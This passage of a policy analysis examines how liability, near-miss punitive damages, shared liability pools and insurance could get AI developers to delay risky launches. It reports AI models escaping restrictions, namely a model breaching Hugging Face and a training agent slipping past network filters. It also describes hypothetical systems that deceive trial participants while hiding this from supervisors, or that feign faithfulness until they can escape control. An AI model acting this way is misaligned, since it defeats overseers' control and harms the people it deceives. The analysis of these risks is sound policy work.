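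The people who run a developer also have their own lives at stake. Suppose a founder would receive 5% of the profit, or $10 billion, and the danger is that the system kills everyone. Waiting a year costs the founder about $500 million in expected income and removes a 1% chance of death. Someone who is already very rich might well accept that trade. But this motive applies only to disasters that would reach the founder, and a cyberattack that ruined a distant country's economy might not. Wanting to survive can also favour speed, since a founder who is old or ill may hope that advanced AI will extend their life.

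Concern for other people could matter more. In the running example, the developer's leaders would wait if they valued a dollar gained or lost by anyone else at about eight cents of their own. This figure accounts for the benefits that others would lose because of the delay. It is a modest level of concern for people who say they are building AI for the good of humanity, though they would also need enough control over the company to act on it.

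### OpenAI's pauses

Private waiting does happen. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026.

The first pause followed a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

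OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored work required.

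These improvements proved insufficient, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On September 20, an AI agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI said it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it had checked the repair and tested the system for other gaps by attacking it. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

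*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described a pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. A developer will therefore sometimes give something up to reduce a risk, even when it expects rivals to benefit.

But a purely self-interested developer might have done the same. If delay reduces the benefit by 5% a year, two weeks of delay reduces it by about 0.2%. The developer in the running example would accept that loss if the chance of danger were above about 0.4% and two weeks were enough to reveal it. Its incentives to wait are too weak when the test takes a year. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is better evidence of willingness to accept a long delay, but the August announcement gave no end date for the hold.

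OpenAI also had unusually clear warnings. Its models had already escaped their restrictions, and another escape could have harmed OpenAI itself or led to legal claims it had the money to pay. A catastrophe might come without such a warning, and the decision to wait would then rest on an estimate that others in the company could dispute.

The pauses were also partial. Some training continued in August, and the company soon went ahead with Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and set out safeguards for its release. Astra was on the market by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of the model had left the company short of computing power. The shortage might have made a pause in training cheaper than usual, since customers could use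 some of the machines the pause freed up.

Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause that rival developers would join. The meeting followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers. This fits the idea that staff can make a developer more cautious, but the security incidents happened in the same period and could explain the change on their own.

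Anthropic, a rival developer, did not pause in August. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have been right, but a developer with weaker safeguards and too much confidence in them would have said the same thing, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the two apart.

### Overconfidence

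Every threshold so far assumes that the developer knows the chance of danger. If it underestimates the odds by a factor of ten, it will tolerate true odds ten times as high as the threshold. The developer in the running example would then launch at once unless the true chance of danger was above 50%.

There are reasons to expect errors in this direction. Trout lists overconfidence among the likely distortions in AI, a young industry with many start-ups funded by venture capital. People who thought AI too dangerous to build would be less likely to found an AI company or stay at one. Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers who are more optimistic than the public will release systems the public considers too risky, even if they pay a tax equal to the harm the regulator expects.

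Leaders who cared about everyone else as much as themselves could still make the wrong decision if they underestimated the risk. If they put the chance of danger at 0.1% when it was really 1%, they would launch immediately, believing that not waiting saved society $80 billion when it actually cost society $101 billion.

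## Making developers liable for more than they can pay

A developer would find waiting more attractive if it had to pay more for causing a catastrophe. In the running example, the developer is indifferent between launching now and waiting a year if the payment is $990 billion, about ten times its reachable assets. At that amount, the expected payment equals the $9.9 billion of expected profit the developer would give up by waiting.

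Writing that figure into law would not by itself change the launch date, because the developer could still lose no more than $100 billion. A legislature has to decide how much the developer should owe and then find someone who can pay it.

### How much the developer should owe

A penalty of $990 billion would still be too small in some cases. The developer would wait only if the chance of danger was above 1%, but waiting is better for society whenever that chance is above 0.5%.

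Making the developer liable for the full $20 trillion would make it too cautious, even if it could pay. If the chance of danger is 0.1%, launching now is worth $1,978 billion to society, compared with $1,898 billion for waiting. But the developer expects $179.8 billion from launching and $189.8 billion from waiting, so it waits, and society loses $80 billion. The error could be much larger if waiting would reveal nothing. At a 1% chance of danger, a fully liable developer would lose $2 billion on average by launching, so it would abandon a system worth $1,780 billion to society.

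*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) raises the objection to strict liability that those who carry out an activity cannot afford to bear all of its costs when most of its benefits go to others. Vaccines are a likely example, since manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits has probably kept some off the market.

One answer, which Ramakrishnan attributes to Shavell and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is to keep full liability and pay the developer for the benefits that go to others. In the running example, the government would pay $1.8 trillion for a safe system, so the developer's gains and losses would match society's. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme, because it would have to work out which uses of a general-purpose system deserve a subsidy.

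The other answer is to scale liability to the captured share, which makes the developer liable for $2 trillion in the running example. If the chance of danger is 0.1%, the developer expects $197.8 billion from launching and $189.8 billion from waiting, so it launches, which is right for society. At 1%, it expects $178 billion from launching and $188.1 billion from waiting, so it waits, which is also right for society.

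| Payment after a catastrophe | At a 0.1% chance of danger | At a 1% chance | Developer waits above |
|---|---|---|---:|
| $100 billion | launches | launches | 9.1% |
| $990 billion | launches | indifferent | 1.0% |
| $2 trillion | launches | waits | 0.5% |
| $20 trillion | waits | waits | 0.05% |
| Best for society | launch | wait | 0.5% |

Scaling requires estimating the captured share, which is difficult. If a court assumed 10% when the true share was 2.2%, the developer would wait at any chance of danger above about 0.1%. If the court assumed 2.2% when the true share was 10%, the developer would wait only if the chance of danger were above 2.2%. Scaled damages would also cover only a tenth of the victims' losses, so compensating them fully would take public money. Even these damages, at $2 trillion, would be twenty times what the developer could pay.

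### The case for liability

With the $2 trillion payment, the developer makes the right choice whether the chance of danger is 0.1% or 1%, and no official has to know which figure is correct. The developer acts on its own estimate, and it usually knows more about its system than anyone else. A regulator that made every developer wait a year would waste $80 billion whenever the chance of danger was 0.1%.

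Liability also doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the danger and writing a rule against it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size. The rule would soon miss dangerous models if developers learned to build them smaller, but a developer that expected to pay for the harm would still have a reason to test them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) goes further and argues that liability deals directly with the main problem of advanced AI, that developers impose risks on other people.

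However, liability relies on the developer's own estimate of the danger, which could be too low. A developer that underestimated the odds of danger by a factor of ten would launch at once at any true chance up to nearly 5%, even if it could pay the full $2 trillion.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) also lists harms that lawsuits cannot realistically address. Election interference is unlikely to give any particular person a claim. A foreign developer may have few assets in the country where it does harm, and governments are often immune from suit. For losses too large to pay, Weil would award extra damages after smaller, related accidents, but some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

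### When liability beats bans and taxes

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) compares liability with other measures in a model of two competing versions of a technology. Either version may be harmful, and society finds out only by using it. Once a version has proved harmful, the regulator can ban further research on it, ban its use, or tax its users by the amount of the harm. Alternatively, the regulator can let people use either version and make those responsible pay for any harm. In the model, banning use always does better than banning research, a tax does at least as well as banning use, and liability does at least as well as a tax.

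An invented example shows why. Suppose each successful round of research adds 1 to the value of a version, and a harmful version does 1.5 of damage. A version that has proved harmful is worth using after two rounds but not after one. A tax of 1.5 would stop people from using it after one round and let them use it after two, while a ban would stop them in both cases. Suppose also that the other version has a 30% chance of being harmful but has done no harm so far. The regulator has no grounds to tax it, so its users ignore an expected harm of 0.45. Under liability, they would take this harm into account if they could pay for it.

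The result depends on some assumptions that fit an AI catastrophe badly:

- The regulator can tax only harm that has already come to light. When Gans lets it tax expected harm instead, the tax can achieve the best outcome for society. The advantage of liability over taxes therefore comes largely from this restriction.
- Providers and users both pay, up to everything they jointly gain from the technology. Gans notes that a real court might hold only one of them liable, which would leave less money to collect.
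- The harm is at most twice the value of one round of research. Those responsible can therefore always pay at least half of it, whereas the developer in the running example can pay 0.5%.

Gans finds that the case for bans grows stronger when the harm is larger than this. The model supports liability for moderate harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it provides little support for relying on liability when the loss could be $20 trillion.

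### Strict liability or negligence

A negligence rule could also avoid overshooting. A court that weighed the benefits to everyone would accept an immediate launch at a 0.1% chance of danger and find one negligent at 1%. But the court would have to estimate that chance after a catastrophe had happened, when almost any launch would look reckless.

Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly because it leaves room for these wider benefits. For example, a developer strictly liable for any misuse of its model's advice about safe doses of a medicine would have a reason to make the model refuse such questions too often. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend strict liability only for some AI harms.

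Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer might go bankrupt, but one of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the limits of this advantage. A developer with $5 billion of assets might cause $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million on safety leaves a 1% chance of disaster, $50 million leaves 0.5%, and $200 million leaves 0.1%. Society would prefer the $200 million programme. A strictly liable developer would choose the $10 million one, which costs it $60 million including expected liability payments. If courts required the $50 million programme, the developer would comply, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if they required the $200 million programme, it would still choose the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy.

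For the launch decision, negligence has an advantage over strict liability only if the test is imperfect. A perfect test removes the danger, so waiting saves the developer the whole expected payment, and both rules require $990 billion. If the test caught only half of dangerous systems, strict liability would require about $1.9 trillion, but negligence would still require $990 billion, because a developer that waited and tested properly would owe nothing for dangers the test missed.

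Lawyers disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence examines the precautions a developer took, so a developer that took every known precaution could escape liability even if it should never have released the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as negligent, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

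Plaintiffs already challenge launch dates in court. In a case over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Even if a court found the testing inadequate, the family would also have to prove that the inadequate testing caused the death. After a catastrophe, claimants would similarly have to show that another year of testing would have revealed the danger. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, but claimants would still have to prove causation.

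Liability of either kind can also discourage the testing that makes waiting worthwhile. A test that finds a danger gives future claimants evidence that the developer knew about it, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that fail to investigate harms or hire independent investigators. But Ramakrishnan doubts this would fully solve the problem, and concludes that outsiders need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

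### Developer, deployer or user

Liability affects the launch date most directly when it falls on the developer, who controls that date. If a hospital that uses the system is liable instead, the risk affects the developer only through the price the hospital will pay. The hospital also has far less money than the developer, so it will ignore an even larger share of a very large loss.

But other organizations control how people use the system once the developer has shared it. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the developer had to pay for the university's mistakes, it might stop sharing its models with universities. It makes sense to charge whoever made the mistake for an ordinary accident, but it makes more sense to charge the developer for a catastrophe if testing could have revealed the risk.

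*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering developers less liability in return for more care. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that opt in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That protection might be valuable to a developer that expected many routine claims. In the running example, however, the developer's expected payments for a catastrophe are only $1 billion, so complete protection from them would be worth about five weeks of delay.

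### Capping the payment or finding more money

A legal cap on damages makes a developer's costs more predictable and may make them easier to insure. It affects the launch decision only if it is below the developer's reachable assets, in which case the developer launches even more readily. In the running example, a $50 billion cap would raise the developer's threshold from 9.1% to about 17%.

A cap is also a poor substitute for scaling liability to the developer's share of the benefit. Under scaled liability, a developer that captured a tenth of the benefit would pay $5 billion of a $50 billion loss. Under a $2 trillion cap, it would pay the whole loss and might wait too long.

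A government could instead forbid developers to launch unless they held enough assets to cover their potential liability. But a $2 trillion requirement would exclude almost every developer, even Alphabet, including when a system had only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. A lower requirement would favour the largest companies, though it would stop a developer from launching through a subsidiary with almost no money.

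Making parent companies liable would also prevent developers from using subsidiaries to limit what they can lose. If the developer launched through a subsidiary with $10 billion, and a court could collect nothing from the parent, the threshold would rise to 50%. Making the parent liable would bring the threshold back to 9.1%, and lowering it further would require a richer parent.

Shareholders could also be made to pay. They would have to contribute $890 billion beyond the company's own assets to bring the total to $990 billion. If they expected such a bill, they would pay less for the shares, so managers would feel the risk before any harm occurred. But the money would be hard to collect, because a catastrophe could destroy much of the shareholders' other wealth, and many of them might live abroad.

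Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and senior officers personally liable in some cases, for example if they failed to hire independent investigators before a catastrophe. They could pay only a tiny part of the loss, but they decide whether to launch, and they gain much less from launching than the company does. In the running example, an executive who cared only about money would wait if the wealth they could lose was more than about five times what they would earn from the launch. Personal liability would be a weak deterrent for a founder with a large stake and a stronger one for a director with savings and few shares. It would do little if the company could insure its directors against such claims.

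### Making rival firms pay the excess

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay as much as it could and the other leading developers would together pay the rest. Friedman bases this on the American state funds through which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

Each firm's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman suggests estimating from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The US agency that insures bank deposits similarly charges banks according to their risk. But Friedman's measures mostly capture size, so a developer that spent an extra year testing the same model would hardly reduce its share unless the formula also measured care.

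Making firms liable for each other's disasters is meant to give each a reason to watch the others. A firm that might have to pay for a rival's disaster would want to know what the rival was about to launch, and would have the expertise to judge it. Firms might share safety tools, agree on outside audits or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman would also exempt this cooperation from antitrust law.

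If the running example has five equal firms, each with $100 billion of reachable assets, the pool holds $500 billion, enough to pay 2.5% of the $20 trillion loss.

The firm about to launch can still lose only its own $100 billion, so the pool does not directly change its decision. Each of its four rivals faces an expected payment of $1 billion, so together they would offer up to $4 billion to make it wait, but it would need $8.9 billion. Even if all five acted as one company, they would wait only if the chance of danger was above about 2%. That is a large improvement on the 9.1% threshold for one firm alone, but they would still launch at 1%. Ten such firms acting together would wait at 1%, and twenty would match society's threshold.

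Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the firms bargaining without difficulty and on their assets keeping their value after a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe could easily ruin the whole industry. Rivals might also object to a safe launch because delaying it would help them win customers. And the pool pays only after a court has held someone liable, so it would have little effect if courts rarely did, as Friedman acknowledges.

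Spreading the cost could also make the launching firm careless. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible firm had run out of money. Earlier help might be justified, for example if the firm was close to an important safety breakthrough. But if rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, the firm's threshold would rise to about 17%, as it would under a $50 billion cap. Friedman suggests treating early help as a loan that the firm must repay.

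### The law in December 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity. Products liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective goods, might apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

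Even if AI counts as a product, the developer's liability may not be strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts have moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings. Products liability also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, although negligence does.

State laws on advanced AI mostly concern transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that also center on safety plans and incident reports. These laws could still matter in a lawsuit because, according to Lawfare, courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. California also bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. A 2026 Colorado law addresses how to divide fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026).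 A New Jersey bill proposes strict liability, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*. Some proposals would expand liability:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
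- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Some federal proposals would limit what states can do. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft in June that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effect on ordinary negligence suits would depend on whether the final wording covered judge-made law as well as statutes.

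The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

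The directive covers deaths, injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not a company's purely financial losses. It also stops member states from capping a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products, as the 1985 directive allowed. Ending that option would not change the launch decision in the running example, because the developer would run out of money before reaching a cap.

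The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused harm through AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI in Europe therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

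## Awarding extra damages for near misses

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe could still pay for a smaller accident. Weil proposes charging developers for the catastrophe they risked when they cause a near miss, which is a harm small enough to compensate but caused in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The court would award victims their losses plus punitive damages reflecting the expected cost of the uninsurable disaster.

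In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures them into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

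The catastrophe did not happen, but the people who deployed the system could not have known that its failure would be so limited. Weil therefore wants the court to make them pay damages for the risk they took when they deployed it.

### Calculating the award

Weil's formula for one victim's punitive damages is:

punitive damages = N × (C / T) × (r / R)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a careful developer would have estimated it at launch. C is the victim's own loss, and T is the total compensable harm the launch was expected to cause. Dividing by T makes the awards add up to N on average.

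The clinical trial example skips this step. A total of $2 billion is right only if the deployment was certain to lead to a case like this one. If one deployment in ten would lead to such a case, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion in that one case.

The last term measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve this kind of accident also halve the catastrophic risk, r is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, r is 0.2. R is the average of r over all the compensable harm. Suppose half of that harm comes from deception, with an r of 1, and half from factual errors, with an r of 0.2. R is then 0.6, and the deception cases account for five-sixths of the total charge. The weights change how the charge is divided among cases, but the total remains N.

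The court also needs a line between compensable and uninsurable harm. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would set the line low at first and raise it for developers that could show they had more coverage.

### The award in the running example

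Waiting a year would leave the developer $8.9 billion worse off than launching now, so a near-miss rule must add at least that much expected cost to an early launch. This calculation assumes that waiting would also prevent the near miss and that the victims' own losses are small. If near misses follow 5% of launches, the award must be at least $178 billion, which is more than the developer's $100 billion of reachable assets. An award of $100 billion is enough only if near misses follow at least 8.9% of launches.

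These are the smallest awards that would change the launch date. Weil's formula gives much larger awards because the expected harm is $200 billion. Like full liability, his awards would make the developer too cautious about fairly safe systems, so the table also shows a tenth of Weil's award, to match the developer's share of the benefit. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Share of launches followed by a near miss | Smallest award that makes the developer wait | A tenth of Weil's award | Weil's award |
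|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 890 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 178 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 8.9% | 100 | 225 | 2,247 |
| 20% | 45 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 18 | 40 | 400 |

An award that takes everything the developer has still helps. If near misses follow 5% of launches, the award adds $5 billion to the expected cost of launching, and the developer waits once the chance of danger reaches about 4.5%, rather than 9.1%. The developer could pay more if the near miss came after it earned its $200 billion profit but before it passed the money to shareholders. With $300 billion to lose, it would wait if near misses followed about 3% of launches.

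But only 1% of launches in the example involve a dangerous system. If only those systems caused near misses, near misses would follow at most 1% of launches, and the award would have to be at least $890 billion. A $100 billion award would work only if most near misses came from systems that would never have caused the catastrophe, and if a year of testing also found those systems' flaws. If testing prevented only half of the near misses, the award needed at a 5% frequency would double to about $356 billion.

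### Catastrophes without a warning

The most dangerous systems might cause no near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that pretends to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Trout (2024) objects more generally in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that accidents related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find.

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers expect no warning. But he told AXRP that it requires only a high probability that each risky system would cause a near miss before it caused a catastrophe, not many actual near misses. If developers believed this, they might take enough care that no court had to make an award. He also expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves. One might have narrow goals and not mind being caught, like the clinical trial system. Another might swindle people online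 to gain resources, then try to take control and fail. Even if a particular system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and the developer cannot be sure which it has built.

How well extra damages work depends on how often launches lead to near misses. If half of launches did, an $18 billion award would be enough, and the developer could easily pay it. If only 1% did, even taking the developer's entire $100 billion after each near miss would add only $1 billion to the expected cost of a launch.

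Some warnings also have no victim who could claim damages. When an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face might have sued, and a court using Weil's method could have considered what else the same failure might have led to. The OpenAI agent that got through the company's network filters that September may have been just as informative, but nobody could have sued over it unless it harmed someone.

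### Preventing the small accidents but not the large one

A developer could also reduce its liability by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it might block an AI agent from recruiting patients without finding out why the agent deceived them. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this.

The formula offers some protection, because rarer near misses lead to larger awards. Suppose the developer cuts near misses from 5% of launches to 1% without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The smallest award that would make it wait rises from $178 billion to $890 billion, so the expected charge stays at $8.9 billion. But the developer can pay only $100 billion, so its actual expected cost falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, and it still gains by suppressing near misses. The protection works only while the developer can afford the awards and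 some near misses still occur.

Weil's other answer is to put heavy weight on how closely the accident and the catastrophe are related. This gives developers the most reason to prevent the accidents most closely related to catastrophe, but it requires courts to identify them. He accepts that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms may not reduce the large risk as much, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

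Ramakrishnan expects liability to make developers reluctant to investigate and disclose risks, and near-miss awards could also make this reluctance worse. Under Weil's proposal, the size of the award would depend on evidence of how bad the accident could have been. The participants in the clinical trial would not settle cheaply if they knew they could win $20 million each, so the developer would save the most money by keeping them from learning why the system had deceived them.

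### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

The award depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the jury in the clinical trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Trout expects courts to improvise estimates that vary widely and leave out much of the available information.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make it before launch, while a jury makes it after seeing how a particular system failed. The jury would still have to judge the risk as it looked at launch, but the accident might show what the developer should have known. Juries would hear from experts on both sides, as they do in other technical cases.

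He also told AXRP that juries need not be precise, because if their errors are random and average out, the developer still expects to pay the right amount. This holds only if the developer could pay every award. Suppose half of juries would award $20 billion and half would award $180 billion. The average award is $100 billion, but the developer in the running example can pay at most $100 billion, so it would pay an average of only $60 billion. At a near-miss frequency of 8.9%, that adds $5.3 billion of expected cost instead of $8.9 billion, and the developer launches.

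A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in which damages rise with the number of danger signs present in an accident. Weil considers its equal weighting of the signs arbitrary and doubts that juries could give a yes or no answer on whether each was present. He would welcome a formula with inputs that juries could estimate easily, but he doesn't think the technical work is ready. A legislature could make such a formula binding.

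Trout also doubts that such an indirect signal would make developers more careful, since they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. The running example supports this worry. At a frequency of 8.9%, a legal team that halved the chance of a $100 billion award would save the developer about $4.5 billion on average. The team would probably cost far less than the $9.9 billion in expected profit that the developer loses by waiting. Trout would rather have the government charge developers for the risk in advance.

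### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that was only careless, or that was strictly liable without fault, would owe none. State legislatures could remove this requirement, but Weil does not expect courts to do so on their own. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability, regardless of malice, but courts did not follow them.

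The Constitution's guarantee of due process is harder to change. The Supreme Court has used it to limit punitive damages in three main cases:

- In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer lost $4,000 because BMW had not disclosed that his new car had been repainted. The Court struck down a $2 million punitive award. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.
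- In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it struck down $145 million of punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would be acceptable, though it left room for exceptions when an especially bad act causes little economic loss.
- In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not party to the case. The jury may consider the risk to others only when judging how blameworthy the conduct was.

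The punitive damages in the clinical trial award are 200 times the compensatory damages. At a ratio of nine to one, the participants would share $90 million of punitive damages instead of $2 billion. In the running example, a total award of $178 billion at that ratio would require a near miss that did nearly $18 billion of actual harm.

An earlier case is more helpful to Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million of punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. The leading opinion, which lacked a majority, considered the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. It gave the example of a man who fires into a crowd but only breaks a pair of glasses, which is close to Weil's idea of a near miss. But the Court later said in *Williams* that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would have hurt would not be in court.

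Weil told AXRP that the courts alone are unlikely to make this change, but that a statute might satisfy due process by warning developers in advance. That would address the fair notice concern in *Gore*, but it probably wouldn't overcome the rule in *Williams*. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs, but the court would still be charging the developer for a risk to other people. A fine paid to the state would avoid that problem, but the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines.

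### Newer versions and bills

Weil still recommends the scheme as part of a package. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February by Weil on combining punitive damages for uninsurable risks with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. His original paper, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, according to Ramakrishnan. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, from October, Weil (2026) called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

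Other recent work considers how to fund large awards. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose bonds whose investors would lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. They estimate that the bonds could initially provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 0.5% of the reachable assets of the developer in the running example. Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. An award of that size would make the example developer wait only if near misses followed about 45% of launches.

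Lawmakers and advocates have taken up strict liability more readily than near-miss damages:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers strictly liable once a disaster had killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, done $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It contains no extra damages for near misses. However, it sets no upper limit on civil penalties when critical infrastructure is involved, so a court might be able to take account of how much worse the disruption could have been.
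- A New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the system, according to BillTrack50. It was in committee in January 2026.
- A Michigan bill on chatbots and children would allow punitive damages, but only if a child had actually suffered harm, as *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* explains. The state attorney general could seek a civil penalty without any harm, which is closer to charging for risk.
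- An Illinois bill takes the opposite approach. It would shield developers from liability for some very large harms under two conditions, one of which is that they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

### What incident reports could show

Data on AI incidents do not settle whether near misses are frequent enough for extra damages to work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses incident databases, lawsuits, company disclosures and measures of AI use. It finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident seem to be rising. It warns that rare, very severe events could come to account for most expected losses.

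The near-miss calculation depends on the number of incidents per launch rather than per use. If the rate per use halved while use tripled, each launch would lead to 50% more incidents. Most of those incidents might be unrelated to catastrophe, so an analyst would have to count the launches followed by at least one harm that a victim could prove in court and that shared a cause with a possible catastrophe. This would take a long time, because developers launch few frontier systems. Ruling out a near-miss frequency of 8.9% at the usual 95% confidence level would take 33 comparable launches without a near miss.

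To show that near misses are related to catastrophes, investigators would have to study their causes. After an accident like the one in the clinical trial, they could repair the fault and then run both the original and the repaired system through simulated tests of more serious deception. If the repair prevented the small failures but left the serious ones as common as before, the accident was weak evidence about the larger risk. Investigators could also check whether a year of testing before launch would have found the fault. Weil told AXRP that tests after an accident could help show whether it might have been much worse.

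Such studies need detailed reports, including on incidents that hurt nobody. But a developer that expected a report to be used against it in a $100 billion case would have a strong reason to leave out the most useful details. A legislature could bar claimants from using the reports in court, which would give developers less to fear from honest reporting but make it harder for victims to prove how bad the accident could have been.

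## Requiring insurance and finding its limits

A developer pays an insurance premium before anything has gone wrong, but pays near-miss damages only after a near miss. If the law required developers to have catastrophe cover before launch, and insurers charged more for untested systems than for tested ones, a developer would save money by testing first.

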